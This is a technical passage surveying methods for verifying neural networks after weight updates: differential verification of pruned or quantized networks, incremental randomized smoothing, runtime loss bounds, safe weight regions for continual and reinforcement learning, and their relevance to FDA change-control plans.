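Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 45 ACAS Xu networks, three digit classifiers and a network that recognizes human activities from phone sensors. They shortened every weight from 32 bits to 16 and tried to prove that the outputs changed by no more than a fixed tolerance. For ACAS Xu, whose scores run from −0.5 to 0.5, the tolerance was 0.05. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 problems, while neither of the ordinary verifiers proved more than 413. On one ACAS Xu property, it had to split the input set into about 66,000 pieces, compared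 with more than 66 million for the verifier ReluVal. On the largest digit classifier, which has 4,096 hidden neurons, it proved only 22 of 100 cases when every pixel could vary by 3 gray levels out of 255.

Later that year, *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) reduced the loss of precision at unstable neurons. Suppose the difference δ entering a ReLU lies between −0.4 and 0.4. ReluDiff would keep only that interval after the ReLU. NeuroDiff bounds the new difference by the lines 0.5δ − 0.2 and 0.5δ + 0.2, which are half as far apart and still depend on the input. NeuroDiff also gives some of these differences their own variables, so they can partly cancel when later layers combine them.

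Paulsen and Wang illustrate the gains on a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons, after rounding its weights to whole numbers:

| Method | Bounds on the output difference |
|---|---|
| Subtract separate output bounds | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| NeuroDiff with sloped lines only | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| NeuroDiff with extra variables too | −1.65 to 1.18 |

The NeuroDiff paper repeated the 16-bit tests with a stricter ACAS Xu tolerance of 0.01. NeuroDiff proved 138 problems, compared with 91 for a version of ReluDiff upgraded with better bounds on each network. On the largest digit classifier, with 24 pixels free to take any value, NeuroDiff proved 99 of 100 cases and the upgraded ReluDiff proved one. NeuroDiff was slightly slower on some easy problems because its extra variables take time to process.

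### Pruned and retrained networks

Shortening weights to 16 bits changes them very little. Teuber and colleagues tried larger changes with the tool VeryDiff, which computes a zonotope for each network and a third zonotope for the difference between them. The three share coefficients for the input, because both networks receive the same input. To measure what the third zonotope adds, they also ran VeryDiff without it, subtracting the two networks' zonotopes instead.

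| Networks and change | Problems | Proved with difference zonotope | Proved without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 5% to 30% of neurons pruned | 306 | 150 | 149 |
| Digits, 5% of neurons pruned | 701 | 352 | 23 |
| Digits, 21% or 51% of weights pruned, then retrained | 3,200 | 484 | 106 |

Many of the problems have no proof because the networks differ by more than the tolerance. For ACAS Xu, VeryDiff found counterexamples in 153 of the 306 cases. The last row is the most relevant to fine-tuning, since gradient descent had changed the weights that remained after pruning. The difference zonotope gave more than four times as many proofs there. It helped very little on ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs, so splitting them works well without it.

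Teuber and colleagues also tried to prove that two classifiers always choose the same label, but using the difference zonotope slightly reduced the number of proofs. To see why, suppose the old network's top class leads by at least zero, and the update can reduce that lead by 0.4. We then know only that the new lead is at least −0.4, so the label may change. The difference bound helps only if the old lead exceeds 0.4, which is the margin the transfer argument needs.

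They therefore proposed a weaker requirement, that the two networks' labels agree wherever the old network is confident. If the old network gives its top class a probability of at least p, that class's score leads every other by at least ln(p/(1 − p)). For p = 0.9 the lead is at least about 2.2, so the label stays the same if the update reduces the lead by less than that.

The tests used small classifiers for particle collisions at CERN, pruned by 10% to 50% and then retrained. Of the 1,600 cases, 1,427 had a counterexample, so pruning had usually changed at least one confident label in the input set being checked. VeryDiff proved agreement in 77 cases and α,β-CROWN in 18. On cases that both solved, VeryDiff was a median of about 325 times faster. However, α,β-CROWN is designed for GPUs and had to run on a single processor core.

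### When direct verification is better

These speed-ups are for proving that two networks are close, and they don't show that doing so is faster than verifying the new network against its own specification. On one ACAS Xu input set, NeuroDiff took an average of 12 seconds per network at a tolerance of 0.05. At 0.01, the average rose to about 250 seconds, and NeuroDiff did not prove closeness for four of the 45 networks. In 2026, α,β-CROWN verified most ACAS Xu specifications directly in under three seconds. The tools are six years apart and the tasks differ, but an engineer with a modern verifier should probably try direct verification first for networks this small.

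Proving that the two networks are close can also be harder than proving the specification, because a single tolerance must be small enough for the inputs where the old output was nearest its limit, even though the output could safely change much more elsewhere. Comparing the difference on each branch with that branch's own margin avoids some of this unnecessary strictness.

The advantage shrinks further as updates get larger. In tests on rice classifiers, Teuber and colleagues found that the difference zonotope helped most when the total absolute weight difference was below 20, with a median speed-up of more than 100 times over plain subtraction. The benefit was smaller for networks with four hidden layers than for those with two.

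If the difference exceeds the margin, the specification may still hold, so the verifier has to check the new network directly. Direct verification is also better at rejecting unsafe updates, because a counterexample to closeness may not violate the specification. On the pruned digit classifiers, α,β-CROWN even found more counterexamples to closeness than VeryDiff did, 110 against 62.

Bounding the difference is most useful when a small update affects many specifications on the same input set. One bound then covers every specification whose margin is large enough, while direct verification may need a separate search for each.

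### A statistical version for large classifiers

Randomized smoothing can certify much larger image classifiers, but its guarantee is statistical and applies to a modified classifier. The smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. If the network gives that label with probability at least p, and p is above one half, the smoothed label stays the same for any change to the image of length less than

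radius = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Estimating p may take 100,000 noisy copies of each image, and a weight change makes the estimate out of date.

*Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reuses the old estimate by measuring how often the two networks disagree. If they give different labels on at most a fraction ζ of noisy copies, the new network gives the old label with probability at least p − ζ. The new radius is therefore σ·Φ⁻¹(p − ζ), provided p − ζ is above one half, so p − ½ is the margin in the transfer argument. With σ = 1, p = 0.8 and ζ = 0.01, the radius falls only from 0.84 to 0.81.

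The saving comes from ζ usually being close to zero. For the same precision, estimating a probability near 0.5 takes about five times as many samples as estimating one near 0.05. The procedure, called IRS, works as follows:

1. While certifying the old network, store its top label, the lower bound on p, its label for each noisy copy and the random seeds that generated the noise.
2. After an update, recreate some of the same noisy copies and run only the new network on them.
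3. Count the disagreements and compute an upper confidence bound ζ.
4. Return the reduced radius, or no certificate if p − ζ is not above one half.

If p was already above about 0.99, IRS estimates the new network's probability directly, since probabilities near 1 are also easy to estimate.

Each of the two estimates has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a certificate is correct with at least 99.8% confidence. This applies to one image and one update. Over 500 images, up to one certificate could be wrong on average. For a single guarantee covering 100 successive updates, the chances of error could add up to about 10%, so each check would need a stricter confidence level and more samples. The stored noise also must not be used in training, because a network trained on those noisy copies might agree with the old network on them but disagree elsewhere.

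For a 110-layer CIFAR-10 classifier rounded to 8 bits, IRS certified 500 images in 0.71 hours instead of 2.91, which is 4.1 times faster, with the same average radius. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the time fell from 27.8 hours to 22.5, which is still more than two and a half minutes per image and far too slow for online adaptation.

Ugare and colleagues tested quantization and pruning, but not fine-tuning. After pruning 20% of ResNet-50's weights, IRS was slower than starting over at two of the three noise levels. A fresh estimate also gave a larger radius than IRS when the new network was allowed more than about 70% of the original number of samples.

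### Checking each prediction as it is served

A system can also limit the difference one prediction at a time, without proving anything about a whole input set. *Reference-Tail Trust* (RTT; Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez, 2026) does this while leaving the deployed weights fixed. RTT lets a learned module change the values inside the network and limits how much worse the resulting prediction can be than the original one.

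The experiments mainly use graph neural networks, which classify items in a graph by combining information from linked items. In the main test, the items are research papers linked by citations. The module proposes changes to the intermediate values at each of the last 16 of the network's 32 layers. RTT bounds how much each change could increase the final loss if the rest of the original network, the "reference tail", processed the changed values. The loss is −ln of the probability given to the correct class, measured in nats. The correct class is unknown during use, so the bound has to hold for every class.

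RTT accepts a change only if its bound fits within what remains of a fixed budget, then subtracts that bound from the budget. The sum of the bounds is a valid limit on the total change in loss because that total is exactly the sum of the changes made at each layer, each measured with the later layers in their original form.

After the run, a separate checker recomputes all the bounds. If they exceed the budget, it tries again with tighter calculations. If that fails too, the system serves the original network's predictions for every item scored in that run.

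The main configuration gives two guarantees:

- **For each item:** every class keeps at least e⁻¹, or about 37%, of its original probability.
- **For each call:** the average loss rises by at most 0.05 nats, whatever the correct labels are.

These guarantees hold however bad the proposed changes are, as long as the bounds and the checker's arithmetic are correct, but they do not ensure that the label stays the same. If the original probabilities are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, RTT could serve 0.33, 0.65 and 0.02. Even a proof that the original network always gives the right class a probability near 1 would not carry over, because RTT could reduce that probability to 37% of its original value, which is less than one half. Such a proof would transfer only if the limit for each item were stricter. A limit of 0.5 nats would preserve any label whose original probability was above about 0.82.

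In a test of 2,048 calls, RTT reduced the average loss by 0.0065 nats. The loss rose by more than 0.002 nats in 12 calls, which puts the rate of such increases below 0.95% with 95% confidence. The system fell back to the original predictions in seven calls. Without RTT's checks, the module's changes reduced the average loss by 0.0039 nats, and the corresponding upper limit on the rate of such increases was 8.81%.

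A simpler method provides much of this benefit. A learned correction applied only to the original network's output, with the same probability limits, gained 0.0056 nats. It took 1.25 times as long as one run of the original network, compared with 1.42 times for RTT.

RTT is less attractive when the update is a set of new weights, because the updated network has to run first to supply the proposed changes. With a retrained network, RTT took 2.24 times as long as running the original network once, while running the old and new networks in turn took 2.00 times as long. A system that runs both can enforce the 37% floor by averaging their probabilities, with a weight of at least 37% on the old network. This works no matter how far the weights have moved.

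## Keeping updates inside a region of weights already proved safe

If a verifier has already proved a region of weights safe, updates that keep the weights inside it don't need their own checks. The weight ranges of an interval network form such a region, but Wei and Liu let the weights leave these ranges and then built new ones. Instead, when an update would take the weights outside the region, the training program can move them to the nearest point inside it. The resulting network is then safe regardless of the data, learning rate or optimizer that produced the update.

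### Moving an update back

In the two-neuron network with a frozen hidden layer, the split at x = 0 showed that the output stays at or below 7 if neither output weight exceeds 7/3, or about 2.33. Suppose a gradient step moves the output weights from (2, 2) to (2.6, 1.9). The program then lowers the first weight to 2.33 and leaves the second unchanged, an operation called projection. When the region is a box, meaning that each weight has its own range, projection moves any weight outside its range to the nearest end of that range.

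Clipping to a box often moves an update further than necessary. The same two branches prove safety for every pair of nonnegative weights with 2w₁ + w₂ ≤ 7 and w₁ + 2w₂ ≤ 7. The closest such pair to (2.6, 1.9) is (2.56, 1.88), about six times closer than the clipped pair. Finding that point is easy here because the safe last layers form a convex set. When several layers change, the safe region can have almost any shape, so in practice engineers use boxes.

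Clipping has to come after everything else the optimizer does, including momentum and weight decay. It works better after every step than once at the end of training. A step usually changes many weights together, and clipping only some of them can spoil what the network has just learned. With clipping at every step, later steps can adjust the unclipped weights to compensate.

### Locally invariant domains

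Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call such a region a locally invariant domain. Let φ(θ, x, y) measure how badly a network with weights θ does on an input x whose correct answer is y. For example, φ could be 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. A connected set T of weights that contains the current ones is a locally invariant domain if

average of φ(θ′, x, y) ≤ δ, for every θ′ in T

where the average is over the distribution that the data come from. With δ = 0.1, every network in T is at least 90% accurate.

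They look for the largest such set, but restrict the search to boxes, where each weight has its own range. To test a box, they take one labeled example at a time and run it through the network with interval arithmetic, keeping the input fixed. This gives a range for each class's score. If the correct class scores between 1.2 and 2.0 and the only other class between 0.3 and 1.1, every network in the box labels the example correctly. If the second range reached 1.3, the example would count as an error, even if no network in the box gets it wrong. The share of examples that pass is the certified accuracy. Computing it takes at most about four times as long as running the network normally.

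Because the method considers each example separately, the certified accuracy can be too low even when the intervals are exact. Suppose a classifier has a single weight w between −1 and 1 and answers "yes" when wx is at least zero. The correct answer is "yes" for both x = 1 and x = −1. For every w, the classifier gets at least one of them right, so its accuracy never falls below 50%. But for each example, there is some w that makes the classifier answer "no", so the certified accuracy is 0%.

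To find a large box, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues maximize

size of the box + λ·(δ − E)

where E is the bound on the error rate and λ is a penalty that is never negative. The search alternates between two steps. One moves the ends of the ranges in the direction that increases this expression. The other raises λ if E exceeds δ and lowers it otherwise, so the box grows while there is room and shrinks when it has grown too far. (The paper prints both steps with the opposite signs, which would shrink the box and relax the penalty whenever the limit was exceeded.)

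The search needs gradients, but accuracy changes in jumps, so the search uses the probability given to the correct class instead. The search can also end with a box that slightly exceeds the limit. A final calculation therefore finds the box's certified accuracy using the real definition of accuracy. The guarantee depends only on this calculation, so a poor search can make the box small but can't make the certificate false.

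### A guarantee about an average

A locally invariant domain for accuracy guarantees less than the specifications considered so far, which cover every input in a set. It limits the average error over a distribution, so a network in the domain can still mislabel any particular input. Even if every network in the domain is 95% accurate, one of them could mislabel every example of a rare but dangerous case.

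The average is also an estimate, because the calculation uses a finite sample. For a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the error rate, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality. To guarantee an error rate of at most δ with confidence 1 − β, the bound on N sampled examples must be at most

δ − √(ln(1/β) / (2N))

At 99% confidence, the correction is 1.5 percentage points with 10,000 examples and 4.8 with 1,000. Guaranteeing 90% accuracy with 10,000 examples therefore requires a certified accuracy of at least 91.5% on those examples.

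One such calculation covers every network in the box, however many updates follow, but only if the examples played no part in choosing the box. A search that widens the ranges until a particular sample just passes tends to produce a box that suits that sample better than new data. The final certificate therefore requires fresh examples that were not used in the search. If the program certifies ten boxes and later uses whichever is most convenient, each certificate is allowed only a tenth of the permitted chance of error, which raises the correction to 1.9 points.

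If the old data are still available, it is simpler to measure accuracy after each update with one ordinary pass over them. The region is more useful when privacy rules or storage limits require the data to be deleted, or when somebody else will do the updating.

### One task after another

In continual learning, a network learns a series of tasks, usually without access to the data from earlier ones. Ordinary training tends to destroy earlier skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. To prevent it, the program computes a region for each task after learning it and keeps later updates inside all the regions. If the regions are boxes, their intersection is also a box. For example, if the first task's region allows a weight between 1.8 and 2.3 and the second's allows 2.1 to 2.6, the weight must stay between 2.1 and 2.3.

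The intersection always contains the current weights, so it can't become empty. It also can't grow, and after many tasks it may leave almost no room for further updates.

Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues introduced this approach in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022). InterContiNet, their method, places each task's box inside the previous one. It first trains the center of the new box as an ordinary network, using a formula that keeps its values inside the old box. It then fixes the center, makes each weight's range as wide as the old box allows, and shrinks the ranges until the certified accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the network's actual accuracy.

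In one test, a clothing classifier was 95.3% accurate on its first task. With the fraction set to 95%, that accuracy should never fall below about 90.5%. With the fraction set to 5%, accuracy still stayed above 90% during the test, but the guaranteed minimum was below 5%. The guarantees apply to the training examples, with no correction for new data. The method estimates the certified accuracy from recent batches during training, so a strict guarantee would need a final pass over all the examples.

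Wołczyk and colleagues split the ten MNIST digits into five pairs and trained a network on one pair at a time. The table gives the average accuracy over all five pairs after training on the last one, for three versions of the test. In the easiest, the network receives the identity of the pair each image comes from. In another, every pair uses the same two labels. In the hardest, the network must classify each image as one of the ten digits.

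| Method | Pair known | Two shared labels | All ten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 96.3% | 64.6% | 19.0% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 97.0% | 76.9% | 18.9% |
| Learning without forgetting | 97.0% | 82.8% | 49.4% |
| InterContiNet | 98.9% | 77.8% | 40.7% |
| Training on all the data at once | 99.7% | 99.0% | 98.5% |

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Learning without forgetting penalizes changes to the old network's outputs, measured on the new data. Neither method gives a guarantee. InterContiNet was competitive with both on digits, but on CIFAR-10 photographs, when the pair was known, it scored 72.6% against 93.0% for learning without forgetting.

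InterContiNet can't handle batch normalization unless the running statistics stay fixed, which rules out many standard image networks. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also found it numerically unstable. They note that its published learning rates range from 1,000 down to 10⁻²⁰, and that its boxes often shrink until the network can hardly learn. Their own method searches for a large box instead of accepting the first one that passes.

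### Results on images and text

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues repeated the digit test 100 times with random pairs of one odd and one even digit, using a small network with two convolutional layers. Their method's accuracy was competitive with EWC and Learning without Forgetting in the two harder versions, and its guarantees were stronger than InterContiNet's. When the network classified digits as odd or even, their method also retained accuracy on the first pair better than the other methods did.

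The guarantee slowed training. Learning two tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for plain gradient descent and 70 for InterContiNet. Finding the region took 13 seconds, which is less than half of the 27 seconds added over plain gradient descent, although Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues attribute most of the extra time to this search. The rest presumably comes from projection and other work during training.

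If some old data are available, the program can compute a new region around the current weights that protects all the earlier tasks. This gives the weights room to move again, which an intersection of regions cannot do because it can only shrink. With 15,000 stored images, the method did better than A-GEM, an established replay method, when any of the ten digits could be the answer. Each new region used 200 stored examples per task, and a certificate based on those 200 alone would need a correction of almost 11 percentage points at 99% confidence.

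In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a whole ResNet18 network was trained on the first task, and then only its final linear layer was updated. The paper's appendix instead describes a small multilayer classifier on top of the ResNet18, but the convolutional layers stay frozen in both descriptions. When the task was to tell animals from other objects, the method was more accurate than the alternatives without guarantees, though its guaranteed accuracy was lower than the accuracy those alternatives achieved. Learning all ten classes one pair at a time was very difficult for every method.

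The tests on text also changed only a linear layer. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues took fixed numerical representations of text, called embeddings, from commercial and open language models and trained a linear classifier on them to detect hate speech. They certified a region of weights that preserved the classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, on the original dataset. They then fine-tuned the classifier on five other datasets, including one of posts with emoji. A second test started with sentiment analysis in English and moved to other languages.

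In both tests, the method guaranteed a useful level of accuracy on the original task. Performance on the new data was sometimes slightly worse than without the constraint. In the sentiment test, performance on the new data was usually close to EWC's and occasionally better.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe this as evidence that formal guarantees can work in real language-model systems. But the guarantees hold only while the language model stays fixed, and they cover a single linear layer, for which interval bounds are exact on each example. Fine-tuning the language model itself would be far harder to certify.

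### Safe policies in grid worlds

In reinforcement learning, a network called a policy chooses actions and is trained using rewards. *SafeAdapt* uses a safe weight region so that a policy still avoids dangerous actions after its weights change. Its guarantee covers every relevant situation in the old task, so it is closer to an ordinary specification than a guarantee about average accuracy is.

The method labels an action unsafe if it has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state. A state is critical if at least one available action is unsafe. The policy is safe if its highest-scoring action is safe in every critical state. The designers must be able to list every critical state, so the proof applies only to tasks with finitely many states and actions. It also assumes that every critical state has a safe action, that the original policy is safe, and that the deployed policy always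 takes its highest-scoring action.

To make the search smooth, *SafeAdapt* adds up the probabilities of the safe actions. If a state has M safe actions and their total probability exceeds M/(M + 1), the most likely action must be safe. With three safe actions and one unsafe one, the threshold is 3/4. If the safe actions total 0.76, at least one of them has a probability above 0.25, while the unsafe action has only 0.24. This test can reject safe policies. A policy that gives the only safe action a probability of 0.4 and two unsafe actions 0.3 each always chooses the safe one, but it fails the test because 0.4 is below 1/2.

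*SafeAdapt* then finds the largest box around the original weights that passes this test in every critical state, and clips the weights after each training step. The main experiment used Frozen Lake, a game in which an agent crosses a 4×4 grid without falling into holes. The new task put the holes in different places. The results are averages over ten training runs:

| Method | Critical states still safe | Runs that avoid the old holes | Runs that reach the old goal | Reward on the new task |
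|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained training | 88% | 10% | 0% | 1.00 |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 30% | 1.00 |
| *SafeAdapt* | 100% | 100% | 90% | 1.00 |

The unconstrained policy was safe in 88% of critical states but fell into an old hole in nine out of ten runs, because one bad choice along the usual path is enough to cause a fall.

In a second game, the agent collected apples and had to avoid poisoned ones. *SafeAdapt* again kept every critical state safe, while the other two methods averaged 93%. It earned a reward of 0.96 on the new task, the same as unconstrained training and more than EWC's 0.86. But its reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91. Each safe apple was worth one point, so the policy now collected about one apple on the old task instead of two.

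These guarantees cover only the old task. If the new task has a hole where the old one had ice, a policy whose weights stay inside the region can still walk into the hole.

The experiments also don't show that a region is better than checking each update. A 4×4 grid has only 16 positions, so a program could run the updated policy on every critical state almost instantly and get an exact answer. A region would be more valuable for a robot with continuous positions and speeds, whose states can't be checked one by one. A proof for that robot would have to bound the network over whole sets of states as well as ranges of weights, and the bounds would be looser.

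### What the region rules out

The best solution to a new task may lie outside the region. Theorems about safe regions guarantee that the old requirement still holds, but not that the region contains weights that do well on the new task. On an 8×8 version of Frozen Lake, *SafeAdapt* succeeded at the new task in 88% of runs, compared with 100% for the methods without a guarantee. The lower success rate may still be acceptable, because unconstrained training left only 49% of the old critical states safe in the same test.

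A smaller region can allow changes that a new task needs and a larger region excludes. For nonnegative output weights in the two-neuron network, the box with the largest area lets each weight go up to 2.33. A smaller box lets the first weight go up to 2.5 and the second up to 2. If the new task needs the weights (2.5, 1.5), only the smaller box contains them.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the box kept growing for 1,000 iterations of their search, but the boxes that worked best for the next task appeared early. Later iterations mostly widened the ranges of weights that hardly affected the output, while the important weights stayed almost fixed. The early layers are also likely to end up nearly fixed. The program therefore stops early, saves several boxes and certifies each one separately, so clipping the weights to any of them is safe. During training, it clips to whichever box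 is closest or gives the lowest error on the new data.

Information about the next task helps much more. In the ten-class version of the digit test, the ordinary search produced a region in which the network reached only 20% accuracy on the second task. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues then used a small sample of the second task to estimate which weights it would need, and fixed the other 82.5% of the weights. The search had fewer ranges to widen, and accuracy rose to 73%. Without such a sample, the best choice of weights to fix gave about 39%. The standard deviations between runs were large for these settings, at 15 to 25 percentage points.

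They also added a term to the training objective for the first task that discourages confident predictions on random noise. Without it, a network trained only on zeros and ones may become so confident in those two classes that its weights would have to change a lot before it ever predicted "two". The added term should leave useful solutions closer to the starting weights.

If the specification is written down and does not depend on lost data, the weights don't have to stay in the same region permanently. While the program keeps training inside the old region, the verifier can prove a new one safe around the current weights, as it does when it rebuilds an interval network. The weights can then move far from their starting values through a series of overlapping regions, each proved safe before they enter it.

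### Planned changes to medical devices

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that safe regions could help companies satisfy regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A significant change to an authorized medical device normally requires a new submission to FDA. The agency's current guidance for devices that use AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains how manufacturers can get planned changes authorized in advance. They submit a plan describing the changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely effects. Once FDA has authorized the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

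The guidance is final but not binding, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A 2022 law gave the FDA the power to authorize such plans.

A plan for a device that updates itself could include a safe weight region. In the December 2024 version of the guidance, FDA suggested that manufacturers "clearly establish boundaries or guardrails" for automatic updates. A list of permitted weight ranges would be an unusually precise boundary, and a program could check each update by comparing the new weights with the list.

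FDA's 2024 text calls for testing each modification against criteria fixed beforehand, but does not ask for a mathematical proof. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore overstate the connection when they say FDA allows planned updates only if a manufacturer can demonstrate in advance that they are safe. A significant change that departs from the plan probably needs a new submission. A region of weights that preserves accuracy on old data could support part of the testing, but the manufacturer would still have to show that the updated device works on the patients it was updated for.
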